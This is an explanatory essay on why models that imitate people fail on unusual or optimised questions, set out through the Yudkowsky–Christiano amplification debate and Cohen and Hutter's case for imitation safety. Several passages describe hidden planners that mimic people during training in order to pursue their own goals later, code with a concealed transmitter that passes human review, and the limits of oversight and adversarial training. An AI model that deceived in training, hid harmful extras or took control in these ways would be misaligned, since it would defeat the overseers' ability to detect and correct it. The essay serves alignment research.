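# Why models that imitate people fail on strange or heavily optimised questions

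## An oracle, a person and a model of a person

A human-imitation model, or imitation for short, is a machine-learning model trained to give the outputs a particular person or group would give to the same input. The person imitated, usually called the "demonstrator" or "expert" in technical papers, is the human whose recorded behaviour supplies the training data. Imitations interest AI safety researchers because a machine that acts like a careful person might be about as safe as that person. But the data covers only the questions the person happened to face. The model still answers questions unlike any of those, and its answers may be untrue or ones the person would never have given. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is and about which questions people should ask an imitation.

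### What the training pins down

Suppose a pharmacist has answered a million questions over her career, and someone has recorded every question and answer. The probability that she gives answer a to question x is p(a|x). An imitation of her is a second conditional distribution, q(a|x), which developers fit to the record. The questions in the record, with the frequency of each kind, form the training distribution. A question is off-distribution if the record does little to determine its answer.

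Fitting usually means minimising log loss. For each recorded question the penalty is −log q(a|x), where a is the answer the pharmacist gave. The penalty is close to zero if the model put nearly all its probability on that answer, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Language models learn to predict text the same way. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, call imitation learning the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models train, with the text corpus serving as the human demonstrations.

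*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves an error bound for this method. Suppose developers choose among N candidate models, one of which matches the person exactly, using n recorded demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the person's behaviour and the fitted model's is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n. Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions differ, and its square ranges here from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they don't overlap. With 2^1000 candidates, the pharmacist's million answers and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 0.0014.

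That error is small, but it is an average weighted by how often each question comes up in training. The model could answer any group of questions that makes up fewer than 7 in 10,000 of the record completely differently from the pharmacist and still satisfy the bound. The bound does not cover questions that never come up in training. Real networks usually do much better than this worst case, because what they learn from common questions carries over to rare ones, but the theorem does not guarantee this. It also assumes that some candidate matches the person exactly, which is a strong assumption to make about a neural network and a human being.

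A model produces a long answer through many small predictions, and an early slip can lead it into a context the person never produced, where further slips are more likely. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, log loss keeps these errors from compounding. However, Sriraman and colleagues show that if the person makes random mistakes and the aim is to match her at her best, the amount of recorded data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. It grows only polynomially if the learner can ask her about the situations it gets into.

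Log loss also favours one kind of error over another. Its average value splits into two parts. One is the pharmacist's own unpredictability, which no model can remove. The other is the KL divergence of the pharmacist from the model, and this is the part that training pushes down. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over all the answers. It is the average evidence, in bits, that an answer drawn from P gives against the idea that it came from Q. The order of the two matters a great deal.

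Suppose customers ask the pharmacist for morphine without a prescription. She always refuses, but the imitation agrees once in a thousand times. Then KL(person‖imitation) is −log₂ 0.999, or about 0.0014 bits. An observer trying to tell from her answers whether they came from her or the imitation would need about 700 refusals to gain one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds that they came from her. KL(imitation‖person) is infinite, because one "yes" proves that the answer did not come from her. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar two-outcome example and notes that a small KL(person‖imitation) is typically all one can expect from imitation training. The training penalises a model heavily for ruling out something the person does, but hardly at all for leaving a small chance of something she would never do, which is usually the more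 worrying error for safety.

### One odd question, three answers

Someone now asks whether 2^61 − 1 is a prime number.

An oracle is an ideal system that answers every question truthfully. Here it would answer yes, because that follows from arithmetic alone and doesn't depend on the pharmacist.

The pharmacist would probably say that she has no idea and ask why anyone wants to know. On a slow afternoon she might try a few divisions. Her knowledge, mood and habits of thought determine her answer, and whatever she would say is by definition the right answer for an imitation of her, even if nobody ever asks her. She can also notice that the question is strange for a pharmacy counter, and that affects how she replies.

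The imitation has no such process to fall back on unless training happened to build one. Many different models fit a million answers about doses and side effects equally well but respond differently to a question about prime numbers. One might return advice to take the tablets with food. Another, built on a network that had first learned from most of the internet, might correctly answer "yes", which fails as imitation because the pharmacist doesn't know the answer. A third might produce her puzzled reply. Which response we get depends on how the network extrapolates from the record, and that depends on its design, starting point and training.

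In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make the point in general terms. A capable language model might internally be a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator with a repertoire of humans, a predictive model of the world, or a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They argue that if we knew only that the model was trained on a prediction task, we could do nothing safely with it, because "it could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". They then work from the stronger assumption that the model is a predictor of the world.

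Even an excellent predictor differs from an oracle. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a model predicts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the model may predict the same picture as if the diamond were still there. Users can ask the model what the camera will show but not whether the diamond is there. Similarly, a faithful imitation of the pharmacist gives her answer about a drug, even when she is wrong.

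The two ideals, an oracle and a perfect imitation, coincide when the question is what a particular person would say. If someone asks an oracle what the pharmacist would say about 2^61 − 1, the right answer is her answer. A perfect imitation of her would be an oracle only about her replies.

### Unusual questions and optimised questions

The question about primes is unusual, meaning that it is rare or absent in training, whether or not anyone chose it for its effect. Most unusual questions arise by accident. For example, a tourist might bring in a bottle labelled in an alphabet the pharmacist has never had to read, or customers might ask about a new disease before anyone knows much about it.

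An optimised question is one that a person, a program or repeated trial has selected for the answer it gets from the model. Suppose a wholesaler wants the model of the pharmacist to approve a doubtful substitute for a drug. The wholesaler's software tries a thousand wordings of the request and keeps the one most likely to get a yes. All of them might be plain English of the sort the pharmacist hears daily, so an optimised question need not look unusual.

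Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training strengthens those that score well, can also do this selection without a human who has a motive. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, discuss assistants that practise on simulated users. They write that if an adversarial prompt coerces the simulated user into cooperating, reinforcement learning at sufficient scale will discover it, even where real people would not cooperate.

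Bits of optimisation measure how much selection has taken place. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) calculates them as the base-two logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The best of 1,024 (2^10) wordings represents about 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million result about 19.9.

The figure depends on what counts as an unselected outcome. For an imitation, the natural baseline is a question drawn at random from the training distribution. The figure also measures only how hard a result would be to hit by chance. As the later post *How to measure optimisation power* observes, a solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better. The figure is also directly linked to KL divergence, because keeping only the draws that fall in some one-in-2^n part of a distribution gives a new distribution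 that diverges from the original by exactly n bits.

### Why anyone wants an imitation

Safety researchers often give the same reason for building models that imitate people: people do not ordinarily cause catastrophes, and a good copy might not either. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version of this view against six published arguments that advanced imitations threaten human extinction. If Cohen and Hutter are right, imitations could do work that would be dangerous to give to other kinds of AI.

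People most often want to use such models for research. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving a predictive model an observation of a researcher starting a project, then having it predict what an observer would see a year later. To do that well, the model has to predict what the researcher would think and do in between. The user gets a year's research without waiting a year, provided the model predicts a trustworthy researcher and not something else that could have written the same text.

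A more ambitious plan is amplification, which builds a stronger reasoner out of many copies of an imitation that pass sub-questions to one another. Paul Christiano described the idealised tree of such copies and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Pace, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, places it within iterated amplification, a proposal for solving the alignment problem. In HCH, a person, say Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies.

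The tower can't answer a question if every Hugh just hands it down. Each copy has to answer what is easy and divide what is hard. If the question is to prove a theorem, the top copy might name three lemmas that together prove it and send each to another Hugh, and the proofs come back up the tree. With ten levels, ten sub-questions per copy and a day's thought for each, the tree contains more than a billion days of thinking, or about three million years. Nobody can run that with real people, so a learned imitation has to take Hugh's place. Nearly every question in the tree then comes from an imitation, so whether the questions stay close to the training distribution depends on how the imitations behave.

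Imitations can also stand in for people whose time is scarce. A human overseer cannot check every action of a fast AI system, but an imitation of the overseer might be able to. It is just as hard to recruit enough customers, patients and students for training. Lin and Tomlin list several training and test environments that use simulated users, including tau-bench for customer service and others for shopping, search and coding.

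### Imitations in 2026

Imitations of people are sold most visibly for market research. Simile, a company in Palo Alto, sells simulations of how customers, employees or whole populations respond to change. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Simile trained its model on interviews with hundreds of people, and that its chief executive said the model had forecast eight of ten analysts' questions on a simulated earnings call. Its clients include the American pharmacy chain CVS, which consulted "agentic twins" of real people, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes how political campaigns have begun to look at focus groups of synthetic voters. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) counted several startups and hundreds of research papers on such "silicon samples" by October 2026,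 and Recht remains baffled that anyone thinks they are a good idea. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, and *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

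Some of these systems are imitations only in a loose sense. Developers of simulated users, for instance, typically prompt an existing language model with a goal and a manner of speaking. That model is usually an assistant, and today's assistants are not pure imitations. They are first trained to predict human text, then trained with reinforcement learning to score well on tasks and get high ratings from the people or programs that grade them.

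The second stage of training affects how models imitate people. Lin and Tomlin describe a simulated patient that volunteers every relevant symptom, where a real patient would forget or withhold some, and a simulated beginner in linear algebra that proves a graduate-level theorem. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether models still count as predictors after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

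Developers often try to keep the second stage close to the first. Cohen and colleagues describe the leading language models of 2024 as reinforcement learners with a penalty on KL(assistant‖imitation), which strongly discourages the assistant from doing what the imitation would almost never do. Imitation training keeps the imitation close to the person, but with the divergence taken in the other order, KL(person‖imitation), so the two constraints together do not guarantee that the assistant stays close to the person. Suppose the assistant copies the pharmacist's imitation exactly, including its one "yes" in a thousand to the request for morphine, which the pharmacist would never give. The assistant's divergence from the imitation is zero and the pharmacist's divergence from the imitation is 0.0014 bits, but the assistant's divergence from the pharmacist is infinite.

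## The view that an inexact imitation loses the person's safety

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised Paul Christiano's amplification proposal. He argued that imitation training tolerates small differences between the imitation and the person, and that these could make the imitation lose the safety it was supposed to inherit. Christiano added replies to the text of the critique, and the two resumed the argument online later that year.

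Yudkowsky started with a point in Christiano's favour, that an exact imitation of a person would have exactly that person's alignment properties, including their scruples and vices. A reinforcement learner that maximises a person's approval lacks this property, because it may find outputs that win approval without deserving it. Yudkowsky named people he would trust with enormous power, including Christiano, and an exact copy of any of them would deserve the same trust. But he didn't know how quickly a copy becomes less safe as it becomes less exact, and he thought this depended on the kind of inexactness.

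### X and only X

To show why an exact imitation would be so valuable, Yudkowsky imagined a developer who wants a program that solves Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily test for this by running the program on many scrambled cubes, checking that it solves them and counting the moves. A learning algorithm can use the resulting score as its training signal. X stands for the property that the score measures.

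Suppose the program the AI returns also switches the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. It still solves every cube in as few moves as before, so its score is the same. The developer wanted a program optimised only for solving cubes in few moves, but no simple score can show that a program does only that, because the possible hidden extras are unlimited.

Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. It favours careless developers, since a team that will settle for X can use the test and start training, while a more careful team must first solve new research problems. He guessed that difficulties of this kind could easily add two years to a project.

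An exact imitation of an honest programmer would avoid the problem. The programmer would not hide a transmitter in the code, so the copy wouldn't either, and nobody would have to list everything that honest programmers leave out. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would achieve this, but said that he didn't find it plausible and that his plan did not depend on it.

*Against mimicry*, his earlier post on the website Arbital, makes a case against relying on it. In the post's example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures, the best imitation is then a robot that fails every time. For that robot, KL(robot‖person) is −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. For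 a robot that sometimes stacks the blocks slowly, it is infinite, because the person never does that. Imitation training normally minimises KL(person‖robot), but that gives no guidance here because it is infinite for any robot that can't stack the blocks in three seconds.

The person wants slow success, a behaviour they never show themselves. Christiano concluded that users of an imitation have no guarantee that it "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and should not want one.

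### Three ways of being inexact

If copies are going to be inexact, it matters what makes a copy "near" the original. Yudkowsky went through three possibilities.

The copy's outputs might differ only slightly from the person's when both are encoded as numbers. Yudkowsky expected this closeness to give very little protection against a clever adversary. Limiting how much the output changes does not limit the harm the change can do. On a pharmacist's label, moving the decimal point turns 1.0 mg into 10 mg, and one altered character in a program can open a security hole.

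Alternatively, the copy might behave exactly like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower. Yudkowsky thought developers would have a pretty good guarantee if they were certain this was the only difference. A slightly duller Christiano might write a slower cube solver, but he would not put a transmitter in it. But it is hard to know that the copy errs only in this way, because log loss does not distinguish a foolish answer from a malicious one if the person would be equally unlikely to give either.

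The last possibility is a copy that human judges cannot tell apart from the person, as in a Turing test. Yudkowsky thought the guarantee disappears for such a copy, because it might do any harmful thing that a human judge would fail to notice. The cube solver with the hidden transmitter would pass this test. He argued that, for the same reason, having a person read the outputs of an untrusted superintelligence first cannot make them safe.

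Comparing predictors with fresh data from real people is a stricter test than relying on a judge's impression, but Yudkowsky calculated that it would take a great deal of human time. Christiano had once described training a million varied predictors, finding where they disagree and checking them there against a real person. Suppose a large system of copies exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor can corrupt the final result by replacing a billion of them. It then needs to move only a millionth of its probability from genuine messages to fake ones, so each genuine message the testers collect counts against it by only about 1.4 millionths of a bit. A million such tests reduce the odds on the dishonest predictor to about 37% of what they were, and it takes about seven million to reduce them a thousandfold. Yudkowsky doubled that figure to about 14 million to allow for predictors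 that get ahead through lucky bets. Each test required a person to think for a day, so the total is about 38,000 years of thinking.

This is the same weakness of log loss as in the morphine example, but at this scale it determines whether the plan works. Christiano's best guess was that a better procedure could work with a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor. By then, though, he had become pessimistic about large ensembles for other reasons and was looking for other ways to achieve reliability.

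### Weird squiggles

In the later exchange, Yudkowsky predicted that real training would produce a model that mostly minimises the loss function its developers chose but has "weird squiggles". These are places close to ordinary inputs where the learned function departs from what the developers intended. His evidence was adversarial examples, in which an image classifier may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change too slight for a person to see.

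For a model that imitates a person, a squiggle is a question that looks ordinary, even to a system that has learned what ordinary questions look like, but that the model answers differently from the person. Hardly anyone would ask it by accident, so tests on randomly drawn questions would miss it, but someone searching for it might find it. Yudkowsky also worried that a capable system would do this searching itself, without an attacker. Any plan that achieves a difficult goal is a strange output compared with a random plan, so a system that searches for such plans keeps giving its own components strange inputs. He did not believe that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles.

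Christiano replied that he didn't really know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. He said that models do badly on data unlike their training data, so developers should collect the new data, retrain and repeat until performance settles. He guessed that a network needs more capacity to classify every altered image correctly than to classify most of them correctly. With enough capacity and data, he thought, training on adversarial examples would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

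Yudkowsky had forecast that nobody would have a competitive form of supervised learning without such squiggles by the time people were trying to build general AI out of machine learning. In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* found that superhuman game-playing systems and large language models were still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. This supports Yudkowsky's view that squiggles exist and persist. It is weaker evidence of how bad they are, since a Go program that loses to a bizarre opening has only played badly.

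The two disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano fully agreed that developers have no reason to expect a model trained on normal inputs to perform well on weird inputs found by powerful optimisation. He planned to train the model on the weird inputs that the system generates. That works if the developers can recover from each failure. A failure that disables the people or machinery responsible for retraining would end the process, and Christiano considered such failures the harder problem.

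### Why a copy may need more ability than the original

Yudkowsky argued that imitating a person exactly generally takes more ability than outdoing them, which makes it hard to avoid these problems by making the imitation nearly perfect. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, than one that plays so much like him that a scholar could not tell the difference. Similarly, a human is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one.

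So a machine that could imitate a person perfectly would have to be extremely powerful, and its developers would need a reason to trust it. Yudkowsky asked why developers who already had a way to make such a machine trustworthy wouldn't use that method directly. Without such a method, they would be running a dangerous superintelligence to obtain a safe imitation. Christiano accepted that imitation is this demanding. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another of his Arbital posts, recommends imitation for very powerful reasoners and warns that practical systems will probably be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others.

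Yudkowsky applied the argument to language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factor the product. Similarly, predicting which mistake a person will make requires knowing the person well, even though the person makes it without effort. Yudkowsky concluded that training gives the models a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

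In his reply, Christiano agreed that such models are predictors and that in the limit they would become much smarter than people. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a human would say, or does that thinking by predicting what a human would say. If a model forecasts the outcome of a news story better by writing out a person's step-by-step reasoning than by guessing directly, some of its ability comes from copying steps that work for people. He expected AI to transform the world well before models reached the limit Yudkowsky had in mind.

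Another comment in the discussion compares the task to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no skill. We can therefore infer little about a model with an imperfect score from the difficulty of a perfect one. This weakens the claim that any useful imitation must be a superintelligence, but a model that falls far short of perfect is still an inexact copy, so it still matters how it differs from the person.

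### A bureaucracy of copies

Amplification needs huge numbers of imitations, and Yudkowsky doubted that a system built from them would keep the person's goodness. Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols, though he knows no Chinese. The man can't express his own taste in restaurants through the answers, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Likewise, good people who operate the parts of a machine can't steer it towards good ends if none of them understands what it is doing.

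Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He considered workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by evening. He could not see how any number of them would invent the method, except by operating a machine they could not understand. If the whole system searched for outputs that its workers approve of, he expected it to find ways of manipulating them.

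Christiano thought that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He denied that he was inferring that the whole would be good just because its parts were. He conceded that well-meaning agents might optimise harmfully without realising it, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can break hard thinking into small pieces, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

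The bureaucracy is also very far from the data an imitation is trained on. The pharmacist's record covers work at a shop counter, with colleagues, customers and a telephone. It doesn't include a day when she is one of a billion copies, given an unexplained fragment of a proof to finish by evening. Yudkowsky thought it was asking a great deal for an imitation to stay both clever and good under such strain. In 2021, commenting on Evan Hubinger's post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he added that sufficiently extreme uses would break even a faithfully simulated person, because they would break the real one. He expected schemes like HCH to fail long before that point because of flaws in the copying.

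Even rare errors matter at large scale. If one answer in a million is seriously wrong, a tree of a billion copies produces about a thousand such answers. If the errors are independent, several copies can vote on each answer and outvote the bad one. But copies of one model share its flaws, so they are likely to get the same questions wrong, and voting then does not help.

### Errors of omission and errors of commission

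Christiano wrote that his imitations would "mess up all over the place", and he aimed to arrange things so that being a lot dumber would not break alignment. This relies on distinguishing errors of omission, in which a system fails to do something useful, from errors of commission, in which it actively does harm. He strongly believed that nobody should rest AI safety on detailed claims about how a model will generalise to a new distribution, but he thought developers could hope to avoid errors of commission there.

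One reason for this hope is that avoiding the worst acts may take little understanding. Christiano wrote in another Arbital post that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not want it to kill them. An imitation of the pharmacist may babble when asked about prime numbers, but it would have to go wrong in a very particular way to start plotting against her customers. Christiano hoped to train systems to stay well away from anything irreversible, which is easier than matching a person's judgement in detail.

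Christiano had another reason, based on how training works. To do deliberate harm, a model has to use its intelligence for a harmful purpose. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. So the parts that would produce a clever and harmful act must already be active during training, when developers can look for them. Christiano warned that this reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong. It does not guarantee that the model will be harmless on a strange question, because the model may still use abilities it learned on ordinary questions for a different purpose.

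The two kinds of error also become harder to tell apart when a system optimises hard. Christiano's example is a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the optimiser works against the person, although the original mistake was innocent. Another participant in the discussions thought that on open-ended tasks an AI would have to generalise as humans do, or honest mistakes would lead to catastrophe. Christiano thought catastrophic honest mistakes were quite rare, and mostly things like accidentally starting a nuclear war, which generalising like a human would do little to prevent.

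### Oversight and training for the worst case

Imitation alone would not exclude hidden harm, so Christiano relied on two other methods to do that. In "informed oversight", a stronger system inspects a weaker one's actions, with some access to its internal workings, and might detect a hidden transmitter that a human reader would miss. Amplification is supposed to provide this stronger system by having many copies of the current model work together to oversee the training of the next.

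The other method is to train for the worst case. An adversary searches for inputs on which the model would behave catastrophically, and developers train the model on those it finds. Developers can also try to prove that no such input exists, or examine the model's internals for signs of one.

Christiano argued that the adversary does not have to be perfectly reliable. If it fails in 10% of its attempts to test a model, those failures are not catastrophic, and developers can run the test repeatedly. An adversary that performs well on average could therefore support a guarantee about the model's worst behaviour. The argument fails if the adversary has a blind spot for this particular model, because repeating the search will not reveal what it consistently overlooks.

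Christiano acknowledged that if finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, the world will find many failures that developers never reach. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that developers cannot simply add acceptable behaviour to the ordinary training objective, because that gives an average-case guarantee, which holds only while the questions keep coming from the same distribution. An early trial in 2022, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, used adversarial training to stop a story-writing system from describing injuries. It roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, but fell far short of producing a model that never fails badly. Christiano had named the difficulty of worst-case training as one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with machine learning might prove impossible.

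### What each side conceded

Christiano accepted most of Yudkowsky's list of difficulties as legitimate. He agreed that perfect imitation was out of reach and could not solve the X-and-only-X problem. If he came to believe that either informed oversight or reliable worst-case behaviour was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. But he thought rival research programmes faced the same problems and had mostly put off dealing with them.

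Yudkowsky granted that trustworthy imitation would avert many of the disasters he expected by default, and that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. For the plan to interest Yudkowsky in practice, imperfect copies, and copies of whole systems of copies, would have to stay as good as the people imitated and together be capable enough for a task that changes the world's prospects. Developers would also need a way to trust the machines doing the copying that required about a hundred trustworthy people rather than millions and slowed the system by a factor of perhaps twenty rather than a million. Christiano was stricter about speed, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a project.

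Yudkowsky still held this view firmly in 2021. He wrote that "the imitated Bobs are imperfect", using Bob as the name of a trusted person, and that if they scale up to vast amounts of work they "kill you". Hubinger agreed with him about straightforward imitative amplification. A model that appears to behave like Bob might be pursuing a goal of its own that happens to produce similar behaviour, and Hubinger considered such a model unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train. He proposed looking for a kind of system that aims only at matching the person's next action, not at any consequences of that action.

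John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued more favourably in the same discussion. He wrote that an AI that imitates humans working on alignment should be at least as safe as those humans, provided that it imitates them correctly and does the kind of research they would do. HCH does not meet the second condition, because it replaces people's normal way of working with a tree of short consultations. Wentworth expected it to be considerably less safe and less capable than the same people doing ordinary research.

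## The view that a good imitation stays about as safe as a person

Yudkowsky wanted a reason to believe that an inexact copy of a good person stays good. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind think an advanced imitation would very probably not wipe out humanity. They place the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to, who they think must defend every step of how it would happen.

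### A poor imitation of anyone

Cohen and Hutter consider a disaster in which an AI gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and Cohen and Hutter think very few people who had it would accept extinction. An imitation that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from people, and so away from this disaster. A reinforcement learner has no such protection, because its training rewards success even when no human would have used the same method.

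This argument concerns extinction only. The pharmacist's imitation could still approve a wrong dose or hand over morphine once in a thousand requests.

Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments, most of which describe one part of the model taking control of the rest. For example, Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model that can simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and that it returns only a plan. If the pharmacist is working out how to restock before a holiday, the routine returns the emails she would send to wholesalers. The routine could do harm only if some part of the model gave it a different goal and then carried out the plan, and imitating the pharmacist requires neither.

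A harder case, which Evan Hubinger and others described in 2019, is a hidden planner that imitates the person during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Such a model needs one part to work out what the person would do and another, the planner, to decide whether to pass that answer on. During training the planner must pass on every answer. Cohen and Hutter remark that a rock could do that job, so training should replace the planner with something simpler or put its capacity to better use. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how developers build the network.

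### Will and ability

Matthew Barnett, commenting in 2024 on a draft of Cohen and Hutter's paper, accepted its conclusion but not its use of history. He wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have "zero data" on who would do it given the chance. Barnett thought imitations were probably safe because they would not become powerful enough to take over. This is a different reason from their having humanlike motives, and a worse one to rely on in the long run.

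Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper for discussion, replied that people's desire for power has limits. Someone who receives $10 million will seldom risk it for a chance at $10 trillion, and an accurate imitation would share that caution. Barnett agreed that people are cautious, but he would be surprised if fewer than one in ten would want the $10 trillion even without other people's broad consent, if they could get it and spend it. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, pointed out that some people want human extinction. An accurate imitation of one of them would be dangerous.

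Choosing carefully whom to imitate largely answers Miller's objection, at least for a model of one pharmacist, but this is harder to do for a model trained on everything people have written. Barnett's objection is more difficult to answer because it applies even to a well-chosen person. Developers can check how well a model imitates the pharmacist only on questions she has answered, and she answered none of them on a day when she could have taken over the country without risk. When Cohen and Hutter write that an advanced imitation "will likely imitate humans well", they are predicting how it will generalise to such a day.

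It may be a good prediction. People leave plenty of evidence that they don't want everyone to die, and a model can learn this without having seen anyone turn down world domination. But we have much more evidence about whether people would accept extinction than about whether they would seize power if it were easy.

### Planning first, human limits later

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) describes one way the prediction could fail. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to their planning process, though not exactly the right one. A person may plan only a few years ahead and want only so much of anything. The model might learn to plan without those limits, which would give it a reason to gather power whatever its goal. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. The mistakes might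 be harmless, or developers might be able to exclude models that plan.

Cohen and Krueger discussed the post later that year. Cohen first thought the worry was about humanlike planning towards a slightly wrong goal, which he did not think would cause a catastrophe. Krueger said he meant superhuman planning, because a planner without human limits is probably simpler to describe than one with them.

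Cohen answered by treating the learner as a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about the person, weighted by how well each fits the data. One hypothesis might be that the pharmacist is a brilliant schemer who wants to sell as many painkillers as possible. Suppose that under this hypothesis she has a 50% chance of trying something drastic on any given day. Her record shows only ordinary days, and each one halves the hypothesis's weight relative to the true hypothesis. After 250 working days, that weight has fallen by a factor of about 10^75. Cohen thought the data would eliminate every such hypothesis almost at once.

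Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was still unsure how decisive it was. He was imagining a deep neural network, which does not reweigh a list of hypotheses. He pictured its learning as a series of "aha" moments, mixed with something like memorising the cases that don't fit the latest insight. The network might learn about planning first and only later learn that people plan lazily, with particular shortcuts and restrictions, leaving a "dangerous window of time" in between.

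A model in that window would predict the pharmacist badly, and developers could see this from its errors on held-out parts of her record. The window is dangerous mainly if the model can act on the world before training ends. A network that corrected its planning only for the situations in the data would be more worrying, because its errors on the record would be small but it would still use the unlimited planner everywhere else.

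Cohen and Hutter reply to a version of this view that a model of the data would be "curiously cumbersome" if it had people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few. Even very thorough human effort, such as manufacturing ever smaller chips, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of the result. They also respond to the suggestion that messy systems might confuse two similar explanations. Training favours explanations that fit the data better, they say, so an advanced algorithm will probably make any small change that improves the fit.

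These replies are convincing wherever the data can distinguish the two explanations. But a hypothesis could match the pharmacist in every situation she has faced and depart from her only when she could seize power safely. Her ordinary behaviour would not count against this hypothesis, so only its complexity would make it less probable than the truth. If it takes 30 more bits to describe than the truth does, a Bayesian imitator with a standard preference for simplicity gives it about a billionth of the truth's weight, however long the record grows. The difference in complexity might also be smaller than that. An ambitious planner of ordinary ability who saw no opening from behind a shop counter might do the job well and wait, and it is not obvious that such a planner takes many more bits to describe than an honest pharmacist does.

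Another participant in the debate over Krueger's post suggested training the imitation against a judge that tries to distinguish it from the person. Even in a new situation, the judge should recognise that the person would not take over the laboratory by force. Subtler methods of taking over would be harder to detect, and the judge might need access to the model's internal workings. Krueger did not expect developers working to a deadline to have a judge good enough for this.

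### A small and expensive target

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem in the 2019 discussion with Cohen. He thought an imitation accurate enough to be safe would take far more resources to create than an AI of human-level ability, because far fewer of the systems that training could produce would be that accurate.

Developers build AI by running a crude search, such as gradient descent, with a great deal of data and computing power. For a generally capable AI, the search only has to find an efficient learner, which can then learn about people for itself. For an imitation, the search itself has to produce an accurate model of the person, using expensive data about that person. A general AI can also choose what to model in detail, while an imitation has to reproduce even quirks that matter to nobody, such as which picture brings back which memory,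 because we don't know which parts of a mind we can safely model roughly.

Cohen thought Dai was comparing the wrong things. He argued that an algorithm for predicting sequences is no more complicated than one for acting intelligently, and that an imitation has to model only a few people, while an AI trying to take over the world has to model the world with people in it. He granted that reinforcement learning needs far less intelligence and data than imitation to play chess, and somewhat less to drive. But he argued that an AI would have to predict how people reason strategically and what would make them suspicious in order to take over the world, so both kinds of system would face the same bottleneck.

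Dai wasn't persuaded that killing everyone requires such a good model of people. He also pointed out that an imitation has to get human values right to be safe, whereas a reinforcement learner can be dangerous with little more information about those values than that people will probably oppose its plans. Cohen replied that the imitation only has to get them roughly right. He argued that an imitation with no regard for human life would be an extremely inaccurate model of the person, and that one with small errors would still pursue its goals "lazily and with common sense", as people do.

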